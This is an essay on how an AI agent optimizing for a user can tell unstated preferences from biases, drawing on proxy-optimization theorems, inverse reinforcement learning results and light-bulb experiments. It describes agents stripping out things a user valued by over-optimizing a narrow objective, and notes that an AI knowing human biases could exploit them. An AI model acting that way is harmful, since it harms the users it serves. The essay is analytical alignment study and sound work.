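# Telling unstated preferences from biases when an AI agent optimizes for a user

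## How an agent can remove something the user valued

AI agents plan journeys, buy goods, schedule meetings and manage money for their users. An agent needs an objective, which is a quantity such as travel time or spending that it tries to raise or lower. But people often make choices that don't optimize any quantity simple enough to measure. An agent that overrides such a choice gives the user the help they wanted if the choice was a mistake, but harms them if it reflected something they value and have never mentioned.

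A person walks to work in 17 minutes, 10 of them through a park. Walking by road would take 12 minutes. The person asks an agent to plan a route that saves time, and the agent picks the road and logs five minutes saved. Whether the person is better off depends on why they walked through the park, and there are at least two possible explanations.

Perhaps the walker likes the park. If each minute of walking counts as −1 and each minute among the trees adds back 0.6, the long route scores −17 + 6 = −11 and the road scores −12. The walker would then have been taking the better route all along, by the equivalent of one minute of walking.

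Or perhaps the park is worth nothing to them and they wrongly believe that the road takes 19 minutes. They then choose the long route because its score of −17 beats the −19 they expect from the road, although the road would actually score −12. Either way, an observer sees them take the same path every morning.

### What the walker's choice can mean

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent how much the person values it. Only the first explanation gives the walker a reward function with a term for minutes spent in the park. The agent's objective, which counts only total minutes, happens to match the second walker's reward function exactly.

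A deviation is a choice that differs from what the agent's measured objective recommends, whatever the reason. The park route is a deviation of five minutes under both explanations, and calling it a deviation doesn't imply that it is a mistake. A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what a person chooses, on the assumption that the choice serves it. Under that assumption, ten minutes in the park outweigh five extra minutes of walking, so each park minute must be worth at least 0.5 minutes of walking. This is right for the first walker, whose true figure is 0.6, but wrong for the second, who has no such liking for the park.

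Urban researchers infer what pedestrians value from the routes they choose. Basu and Sevtsuk (2022), in *How do street attributes affect willingness-to-walk?*, fitted a statistical model of route choice to 11,165 GPS tracks from Boston and used its coefficients to estimate "willingness-to-walk", the extra distance people would walk for a given street feature. Sevtsuk, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *A big data approach to understanding pedestrian route choice preferences*, used such a model in San Francisco to replace the distance people cover with a "perceived distance". According to Streetsblog Mass' *MIT research finds increasing heat makes cities measurably less walkable* (2025), Basu and his co-authors found that pedestrians would walk 81 metres further on average, about a minute, to avoid a hotter route.

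Two studies that share an author, Carlo Ratti of MIT's Senseable City Laboratory, show how much depends on the assumption. *Desirable streets* (Salazar Miranda, Fan and colleagues, 2021) compared thousands of walks in Boston with the shortest available paths and treated people's willingness to deviate as a measure of a street's scenic and experiential value. The streets that people left the shortest path to use had better access to parks, among other things. The second study, described in MIT's *How the brain navigates cities* (2021), covered more than 550,000 paths by more than 14,000 people in Boston and Cambridge. Its researchers attributed the longer routes to a mental shortcut in which people set off in the direction that points most nearly at their destination, even when another route would be shorter.

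People tended to take different routes out and back, which favours the shortcut because a taste for parks should affect both directions equally. This evidence is only suggestive, since someone who is rushed in the morning and has time in the evening might also take two routes, and both explanations could be true of the same street.

In the first explanation, the user has a tacit experiential preference, meaning that they like some quality of doing or undergoing a task but have not said so and may be unable to. "Tacit" comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's work on knowledge that people use without putting it into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) draws on the sociologist Harry Collins's later distinction between somatic tacit knowledge, which people acquire through their bodies in dealing with the natural world, and collective tacit knowledge,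 which they acquire by living in a society. A feeling for shade and quiet would be mostly somatic.

Some evidence suggests why a walker might not mention liking greenery. *Global path preference and local response* (2023) models 410 observed walks, separating each pedestrian's overall plan from their street-by-street reactions. Greenery had a clearly positive estimated effect in the local reactions (0.139), but its estimated effect in the overall plan (0.072) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If people respond to trees when they see them, a walker who lists what matters in a route before setting out may well omit them.

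Asking the user more questions would not necessarily reveal what they value. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for how agents collaborate with users, includes preferences that direct questions cannot elicit and that users recognise only once the agent shows them the relevant information. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) likewise notes that misalignment may arise when people cannot fully articulate what they want.

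The second explanation involves a bias, which here means a systematic influence on choice that the person would reject once informed and given time to reflect. The walker who switches after learning that the road takes 12 minutes had a bias. Ratti's own case is harder to classify. As a graduate student, he noticed that he walked one way to his office and another way back, which frustrated him, so he seems to have rejected the habit. But he also argues that the mental shortcut frees the brain for other things, such as watching for cars. A person who accepted that argument might keep the habit, in which case it would not be a bias.

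Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a definition like this can work. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the practice of treating departures from rational-choice theory as mistakes and then reconstructing what people would have preferred had they reasoned correctly. They argue that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological exterior. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions their claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of satisfying them. A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, keeps the idea of purification but bases it on structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes, which requires no inner agent.

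The walker's wrong belief about the number of minutes is an easy case, because a fact can correct it without changing the walker's aims. The objection is stronger when reflection would itself create the preference, or when two sessions of reflection would lead to different preferences.

### Why an omitted quality falls

The agent's choice of the road follows from a general result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values L attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only J of them, where J < L. The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are feasible. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's objective depends only on the J attributes and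 rises with each of them. The agent eventually raises this objective as high as the constraint permits, whatever search method it uses.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose one omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave the objective unchanged but create slack in the constraint. The agent could use that slack to improve an attribute that the objective includes, which would raise the objective. The original state was therefore not the best available, so the process could not have settled there.

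Suppose side paths let the walker spend anywhere from zero to ten minutes in the park. Ten park minutes add five minutes to the walk, so each adds half a minute. Cutting one park minute therefore improves the agent's objective by 0.5. The walker who likes the park also gains that half minute, but loses park time worth 0.6 minutes to them. Each further cut has the same effect, so after ten cuts the agent has saved five minutes and the walker is the equivalent of one minute worse off.

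An agent can remove the park from the walk without being hostile to parks or knowing that the park exists. This happens only if visiting the park uses the resource the agent is trying to save, here the walker's time. If the park had been on the shortest route, the time-saving route would still have gone through it.

### When the fall does harm

An attribute falling to its minimum is not necessarily a loss to the user. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome may still be optimal. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth adds that their proof does not use the assumption that the person values the omitted attribute. The proof therefore also covers the second walker, who gains five minutes when the park minutes go to zero.

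To guarantee harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states giving the person at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, any change pushed far enough becomes either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds if and only if, for any objective that omits some attribute, setting the minimum of an omitted attribute low enough lets optimization reduce utility to any level. A referee on the NeurIPS review page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) wrote, more plainly, that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad region.

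The paper's example is a content platform with four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four values, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split gives each goal 5, for a total of 20. If an agent optimizes only revenue and engagement, those two end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Utility rises at first, then levels off and drops quickly, so early results give no warning of the loss.

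Neth finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a floor can leave the person better off even when the condition holds. In his example, total value is happiness plus beauty, and an agent that maximizes only happiness produces a state worth about 4.25. Someone who starts with 3 of each, worth 6, loses value, but someone who starts with 2 of each, worth 4, gains slightly, and the condition holds in both cases. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail people with such utility functions.

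The first objection holds for the walker. Park minutes cannot go below zero, so the damage is limited to one minute, and the "arbitrarily bad" part of the theorem does not apply to a commute.

Neth's replacement, which he calls Actual Balance, suits the case better. It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today and that every feasible state with this feature at its floor is worse than today. Optimization then ends below the starting point. The first walker meets the requirement, since a route without the park scores at best −12 against the present −11. The second does not, since −12 beats −17. So the condition that decides whether the agent does harm is the very thing in doubt. (Neth also stresses that these are long-run results, with no rate attached. With two routes on the map, the long run arrives on the first morning.)

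Listing the park in the objective would not be enough either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study agents whose objective includes every attribute the person values but may trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, such an objective can leave the person as badly off as any state on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where one attribute can rise only if another falls, but not worse off than all of them. In their example, a restaurant agent whose objective rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

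For the walker, the break-even value of a park minute is 0.5. An agent that values a park minute at 0.4 scores the long route at −17 + 4 = −13 and chooses the road, even though its objective includes the park. Cross and colleagues show that harmful objectives exist, but not how often training would produce one.

Random error in the measure is a separate problem from omission. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the result of hard optimization then depends on how common extreme errors are relative to extreme values of the true goal. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization goes from useless to harmful.

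### The two errors

An agent that chooses the walkers' routes can mistakenly override a real preference by sending the first walker along the road, or preserve a bias by leaving the second walker in the park. The scores below use the true length of the road.

| | Agent switches to the road | Agent keeps the park route |
|---|---|---|
| Walker likes the park | −12 (loses 1) | −11 |
| Walker misjudges the road | −12 | −17 (loses 5) |

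Over 220 working days, with a walk each way, the first error is equivalent to about seven extra hours of walking and the second to nearly 37. The gap is this large because 0.6 per park minute is just above break-even. At 1.0 the two errors are equally bad, and at 1.5 removing the park is twice as bad as keeping the detour. Cross and colleagues cite a 2018 result that behaviour alone cannot settle an irrational person's preferences, so observing more mornings will not tell the agent which walker it serves.

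Both errors are hard to notice. If the agent removes something the walker valued, it logs five minutes saved, just as it would for a real improvement, and the walker may notice only that the mornings have become duller. If the agent preserves a bias, nothing changes, so nothing prompts anyone to check.

The obvious safeguard against the first error is to hold constant every attribute the objective omits, but this can lead to the second error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent with this safeguard can raise its objective without harming the person, provided that the objective values the listed attributes as the person does. Such an agent would look for time savings only among routes with ten minutes in the park. This protects the first walker but leaves the second taking a detour that one correct fact would have ended.

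The agent could also optimize less hard, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that discuss this. When the agent is adjusting something on a continuous scale, optimizing less hard could stop it before the losses grow large, but an agent choosing between two routes can't stop partway.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent whose user revises the objective at regular intervals. In their model, this can guarantee steady improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the user to react. Neth objects that the user would have to measure every attribute, including those left out of the objective because nobody could measure them. He proposes the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse and then trying a better objective. Even then, the user must notice the decline and connect it with what the agent did,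 which is hard when the effect may come late or have some other cause.

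## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a preference from a bias

An agent that doesn't know why the walker takes the park route could watch for longer, logging a year of mornings and noting what the walker does when it rains or when a path closes. It could then search for the reward function behind that behaviour, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Economists have a parallel tradition of inferring preferences from choices made over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and note that both assume people maximize expected reward, given what they believe.

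The method works at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The fitted preferences reflect trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. But if thousands of people avoid a street because they wrongly think it is slow, the fitted reward function will give that street a lower reward, just as it would if they disliked the street.

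More data would not fix this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour leaves their preferences open. (The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, and it is the 2018 result that Cross and colleagues cite.)

### A person as a planner and a reward function

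The proof uses a simple model of a person in a world. The world has a set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability for each state an action might lead to. A reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A policy π lists the action the person takes in each state. The planner p is the process that turns the person's reward function into behaviour, so p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy if together they produce it.

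They also assume that the agent already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in states that never come up, so the problem cannot come from too few observations.

Both explanations of the walker's choice fit this model. In one, the planner picks the route with the highest score, and the reward function includes a term for the park. In the other, the reward function counts only minutes, but the planner adds seven minutes to the road's time before choosing. Both produce the park route, and rescaling the scores to lie between −1 and 1 doesn't change that.

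### Every reward function fits every policy

The theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. A planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives proves this. The theorem also states that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy, which is true by definition.

An agent that knows nothing about the planner behind a walk can infer that the walker loves parks, hates parks or loves lamp posts, because each preference is compatible with the same walk under some planner.

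Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that doubling every score, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This is harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes also stays the same. The second is that a single situation may reveal too little, but observing an optimal person in enough different environments resolves this. If a walker were known to be rational, an agent could shorten the road minute by minute until the walker switched to it, and so learn how much the park is worth to them.

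That solution fails once the planner is unknown. A walker might have no special liking for the park but lose track of time there, so that each minute in it feels like only 0.4 of a minute. This walker scores any route at minus its length plus 0.6 for each park minute, exactly as the walker who likes the park does. The two will therefore choose the same route on every possible map, even though one has a preference and the other has a bias.

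The theorem still applies if the walker is told how long the park route really takes. The information puts them in a new state, and their reaction is another part of the policy. If they switch to the road, the agent can interpret the switch as correcting a mistake, or as wanting to seem sensible in front of someone who has just mentioned the time. Most people would find the first explanation far more likely, but they would be relying on something other than the behaviour.

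How badly could an agent do if it picked the wrong reward function? Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. The regret of a policy is the gap between the best expected reward available and the reward the policy gets. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function:

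max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

With two routes, suppose the agent always picks the road. If the walker's true reward is 1 for the park and −1 for the road, the regret is 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin each morning would halve the agent's worst-case regret to 1, and no strategy could lower it further. This bound applies to an agent that can't rule out any reward function, so it doesn't predict how real agents will perform. But it means that fitting a person's behaviour perfectly doesn't by itself protect against high regret.

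### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Many of the explanations above are silly, and scientists usually rule such explanations out by preferring simpler ones. "No free lunch" theorems show that no method works well without assumptions, but they generally no longer apply once simpler hypotheses receive more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the theorem about separating preferences from biases still applies.

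They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. If a planner and reward function are compatible with the walker's policy, a very short extra program can produce the policy from them by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But short programs can also build three degenerate pairs directly from the policy, which makes these pairs about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

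| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy, whatever the reward function | 0 everywhere | Walks by rote and values nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Wants every turn they make, for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Dislikes every turn they make and always does what they dislike most |

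An agent that relied on these pairs would serve the walker very badly. If it thought the walker valued nothing, it could send them anywhere, and if it thought they wanted every turn they make, it would preserve every detour and mistake. Favouring simple explanations therefore pushes the agent towards treating all behaviour as habit or all of it as preference, when it needs to know which parts are which.

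Even if a sensible explanation turned out to be simple, it would have a mirror image of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite. For any planner p, define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R gives p(R), the observed policy, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. The mirror image of the walker who likes the park enjoys walking at 1 a minute, dislikes the park at 0.6 a minute, and always picks the route with the lowest score. The park route scores 17 − 6 = 11 and the road scores 12, so they take the park. An agent that accepted this explanation would look for the longest route that avoids the park.

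All of this depends on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language that encodes the sensible explanation of the walker as the single symbol 0 and makes every other explanation extremely long, but that would build the answer into the language. Switching between two languages changes complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can apply a planner to a reward function, reverse a sign or search for the largest value. Ordinary languages meet this condition.

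Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalizing the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial. Penalizing running time also fails, at least if planners can read a reward function's code and take shortcuts. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does exclude the three pairs in the table, but the agent could then mix those pairs, for instance by treating the walker as acting by rote on some streets and as wanting every turn on others.

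Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about degenerate and reversed pairs, given a reasonable language. They also conjecture that any explanation people would endorse is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because human irrationality is full of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. The conjecture seems plausible, but the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, its reversed version would still be almost as simple.

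### What a normative assumption adds

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so these judgements must rest partly on premises that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such premises about what counts as a preference or an error. Examples might be that people are at least moderately good at getting what they want, or that someone who is wrong about a journey time would rather know the correct one.

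Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the point to the data used to align AI systems with human values. Records of choices, rankings and corrections describe what people chose, and collecting more of them doesn't settle what they ought to have chosen. One reply is to assume a normative framework and use the data only to estimate its parameters. *The Specification Trap* counters that even assuming that values take the form of a utility function is a normative commitment. That seems right, but it doesn't make the reply useless, because even if some assumption is unavoidable, it matters how much an agent has to assume and how far wrong it goes when an assumption is slightly off.

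An assumption can also concern what happens inside a person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were even stronger. She may want to win his money and be judging her odds from the cards. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and be judging from his confidence that he has the better hand. These aims are opposite, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, one could check whether the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That assumes the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and nobody has such labels for the parts of a human brain.

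### Modelling particular biases

The most direct way to supply a normative assumption is to write down some biases in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by d steps counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

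Simulated people walk around a small grid looking for lunch. A "naive" person sets off for a vegetarian café without foreseeing the temptation of a doughnut shop on the way, and gives in when they pass it. A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The algorithm uses the observed path to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise.

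In one case, someone chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model that assumed people choose consistently over time inferred that they preferred doughnuts. The full model, which allowed for inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, because their one roundabout trip there looked like an effort to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

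This is encouraging but weak evidence. The interval around 54% includes 50%, and agreement with human judges shows only that the model shares their assumptions. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. In two other experiments, with 120 and 71 participants, people explained single trips. When they knew that the walker had accurate information and usually preferred the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation. When they knew neither, they more often mentioned a false belief or a plain preference, the two explanations of the route through the park.

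Applying the same kind of model to the park shows how much the assumed numbers matter. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between the two explanations and assumes that people choose better-looking options more often, with the noise parameter set at 1. If the walker likes the park, the park route looks better to them by 1, and they should take it on 73% of mornings. If they misjudge the road, the park route looks better by 2, and the figure rises to 88%. After the walker takes the park route ten mornings in a row, the agent would put the odds at more than six to one in favour of a mistake. But if a park minute were worth 0.7 instead of 0.6, the park route would look better by 2 under both explanations, and no number of mornings would shift the odds. The agent is learning how large the advantage seems to the walker, and its conclusion about bias follows from the numbers it started with.

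### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so it would be convenient to learn them from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before a deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An algorithm that allows only for random error can't distinguish between a student who underestimated the work and one who wanted to finish even later.

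Shah and colleagues replaced the fixed planner with one learned by a neural network. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add assumptions. They assumed a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal, or that the agent knows the person's true reward function in some of the tasks.

The test used simulated people moving around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. A method's score is the share of the maximum true reward that an agent would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function, averaged over all the types.

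| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is optimal apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with rewards known for 7,000 of the tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, but the version that learned it from scratch collected almost no reward. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed put, that version correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's actions, against 63.6% for the version that began with an optimal planner, even though it had inferred a nearly worthless reward function. This result illustrates the theorem experimentally, and it means that an agent's success at predicting a user is poor evidence that it has understood what they want.

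Shah and colleagues concluded that the imprecision of their networks outweighed the benefit of learning biases. For an optimal person, an exact planner reached 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% and 86.2% for the two learned versions. That comparison favours the exact planner, though, because it assumes the person is optimal, which was true in this case. It averaged only 71.9% across all the types of person and got 8.7% for a person who was optimal apart from noise, so an exact planner is a good choice only for an agent that already knows how the person plans.

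### When the bias model is right and when it is wrong

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) deliberately separated these two situations. They simulated their subjects because nobody has an independent record of a real person's true reward function. An experimenter who inferred it from behaviour or questionnaires would first have to make assumptions about the person's biases.

Researchers altered the standard equation for optimal planning one part at a time to produce noise, optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion, short-sightedness and other irrationalities. They then ran exact inference in 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, followed by tests in a gridworld and a driving simulator.

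When the agent knew the bias exactly, a biased person could be more informative than a rational one. In the random worlds, every irrationality except the one based on loss aversion made the person more informative at some setting. In the driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four reward functions, so watching them revealed almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, which removed about half of the agent's uncertainty.

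The same thing can happen on the way to work. One walker is indifferent to parks and another dislikes them at 0.4 a minute. If both know the road takes 12 minutes, both take it, and the agent learns nothing about how either feels about parks. If both believe the road takes 19 minutes, the indifferent walker goes through the park (−17 for the park, −19 for the road) and the other takes the road (−21 for the park, −19 for the road). An agent that knew about their false belief could tell them apart from one morning's choices.

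The agent did much worse with a wrong model of the person. If it assumed random noise when the simulated person had a systematic bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. But an approximate model was often good enough. In many cases, an agent that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noise, and confusing two kinds of short-sightedness did little damage.

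These three studies date from 2016 to 2021 and use toy problems. They suggest that normative assumptions can be useful without being exact if they are roughly right about the kind of error a person makes. None of them shows that an agent could work out which kind a real person makes.

### What later work adds

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions for how far a person can depart from the standard models of behaviour before the inferred reward function becomes wrong. They also argue that no realistic model of people will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how behaviour only partly determines both an agent's reward and its model of the world.

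In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead assumed that the reward function was known and inferred the bias, in this case a tendency to notice or overlook certain objects while driving. In a simple driving game with 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less well, because hitting a parked car carried such a heavy penalty that drivers tended to pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic data, using about 12 minutes of driving from each.

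Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who overlooks ice by inferring that the driver likes ice. It fitted the behaviour badly. This test can detect bias only because the liking had to take a simple form. A reward function free to take any form could fit the behaviour by rewarding each action the driver took, as in the degenerate pairs. Banerjee and colleagues leave two tasks to future work, inferring rewards and biases together and testing on human drivers.

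Another assumption is that people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person whose choices improve with experience until their average shortfall per choice vanishes. An observer can then identify the person's best action but, in general, can't tell how they value the others. The proof uses the example of a person who always takes the same action, who might value only that action or value all of them equally. If the person's estimates become accurate and they keep choosing with a known kind of noise, the observer can also recover how they value the other actions, because their occasional lesser choices show how the options compare.

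For the walker, this would mean trusting old habits more than new ones, since a mistake should have disappeared after a few years. But someone who is sure that the road takes 19 minutes may never try it, and so has no experience to learn from. The assumption is safest where people regularly try the alternatives.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) treats a person's first demonstrations as reliable only for the features they were attending to, then asks for new demonstrations focused on the neglected ones. Both sets inform one reward function. This approach assumes that people's behaviour reveals more of what they want about a feature when they are thinking about it, which the demonstrations can't establish.

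A good model of someone's biases also carries a risk. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, summarizes work with Rebecca Gorman which concludes that an AI system's knowledge of human irrationalities is more dangerous than its knowledge of human values. A system with knowledge only of people's values has to provide what they value, while one with knowledge of their weaknesses can exploit them without giving anything in return. Methods that infer biases before preferences produce this more dangerous knowledge as an intermediate step.

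### Whether a few labelled examples would be enough

An optimistic reply accepts the theorem but denies that it matters much in practice. Perhaps an agent needs only a few normative assumptions, given as examples that people have labelled. Someone could label a case of anchoring as a bias, add that people are at least weakly rational and often fail to think of options they have never seen, and let the algorithm generalize. People's approval could supply more labels. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit, and such a gap between what people do and what they approve of hints at a bias. Approval has its own biases, but comparing it with action should still help if the two are biased in different ways.

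Chan and colleagues' results give this reply some support, since a rough idea of the right type of bias was often enough. Shah and colleagues' experiment is less favourable. Knowing the true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, a generous number of labels, raised the average by only about three points over the version that assumed near-optimality. Each simulated person also had the same bias in every task, which makes generalizing easier than it would be with real people.

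Armstrong raises a more basic difficulty, which is that "bias" covers different kinds of things. Limited computing power changes how someone predicts consequences. Weakness of will changes how much weight they give short-term wishes relative to long-term ones. A prejudice, by contrast, has the same form as a preference, and people may count it as a bias only because they would rather not have it. Even a preference that someone endorses can become a bias if it conflicts with their other preferences and they override it when trying to make them all consistent.

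The park route could involve several of these. The walker may be wrong about the road, may turn left out of habit, or may avoid the road because of one unpleasant morning years ago. An agent trained on labelled mistakes about journey times might learn to correct the wrong belief. The labels would help little with the unpleasant memory, which affects the walker's choices just as a dislike of the road would. Some people would want to be rid of such a dislike, while others would consider it a good reason to walk through the park.

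## Light bulbs: informing people and seeing what they still choose

A wrong belief about a journey time is easier to test for than an unpleasant memory, because someone can tell the walker the true time and see whether they switch to the road. This test also needs a normative assumption, which most people would accept, that a choice made with the right facts is a better guide to what someone wants than one made without them.

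Economists have run a test like this on light bulbs. In 2010, American shoppers could buy incandescent bulbs or compact fluorescents (CFLs), which used a quarter of the electricity and lasted about eight times as long. Replacing a 60-watt incandescent with a CFL saved about $5 a year, yet only 28% of the household sockets that could hold a CFL had one. Shoppers may have underestimated or ignored the running costs, or they may have liked the light of incandescents and disliked CFLs, which contain mercury and take time to warm up. Many countries were adopting bans on incandescents, and many advocates argued that a ban would protect buyers from their own mistakes. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) tried to measure how large those mistakes were.

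### Two experiments

The first experiment took place online, with 1,533 people from a panel designed to represent the US population. Each had $10 to spend on either one CFL or a package of four incandescents. Both packages normally sold for about $4, but participants chose between them at 15 different pairs of prices, ranging from a free CFL and $10 incandescents to the reverse. The prices at which someone switched showed how much more they would pay for the CFL than for the incandescents, which is their relative willingness to pay. Most participants made all 15 choices, read two screens of information and then made the choices again. The researchers picked one choice at random, shipped those bulbs and charged for them, so people had a reason to answer carefully.

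The treatment group saw a screen comparing the total cost of eight years of light, which was $56 for incandescents ($8 for bulbs and $48 for electricity) and $16 for a CFL ($4 and $12). The screen included a chart and an audio recording of the text. The group also took a quiz on the $40 difference, and 89% had typed the right answer after two attempts and a correction. The comparison group read about the number of bulbs in American buildings and changes in bulb sales, with nothing to distinguish CFLs from incandescents.

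The information raised people's willingness to pay for the CFL by $2.30 on average. When the two packages cost the same, about 77% of the treatment group chose the CFL. The comparison group's share was 65%, according to *The Lightbulb Paradox*, a summary of the study by the research centre J-PAL. So nearly a quarter of the people who had just read that incandescents cost $40 more to use still chose them.

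In the second experiment, research assistants approached 1,561 customers in the lighting aisles of four large stores in Boston, New York and Washington, and 1,087 of them completed a survey. A random half then saw the energy costs of both kinds of bulb, calculated for the wattage, number of bulbs and daily use they had in mind. Everyone received a coupon for 10% off any bulbs, and a random half received an extra 20% off CFLs.

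The extra discount, worth about 63 cents a bulb, raised the CFL share by about 10 percentage points. The information raised it by 0.4 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −5.0 to 5.8. Of the 794 customers who bought a bulb that a CFL could replace, only 38% bought a CFL.

The stores already displayed information about electricity use, so some customers may have had little left to learn. But market share can stay the same even when information corrects people's mistakes. If one shopper overestimates the savings from a CFL and another underestimates them, correcting both may make them swap purchases, which leaves the share unchanged. Allcott and Taubinsky calculated that, with demand like that in the stores, information could change people's valuations by an average of $2 without changing the market share. The online experiment therefore measured each person's valuation twice.

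### From a change of mind to a measure of bias

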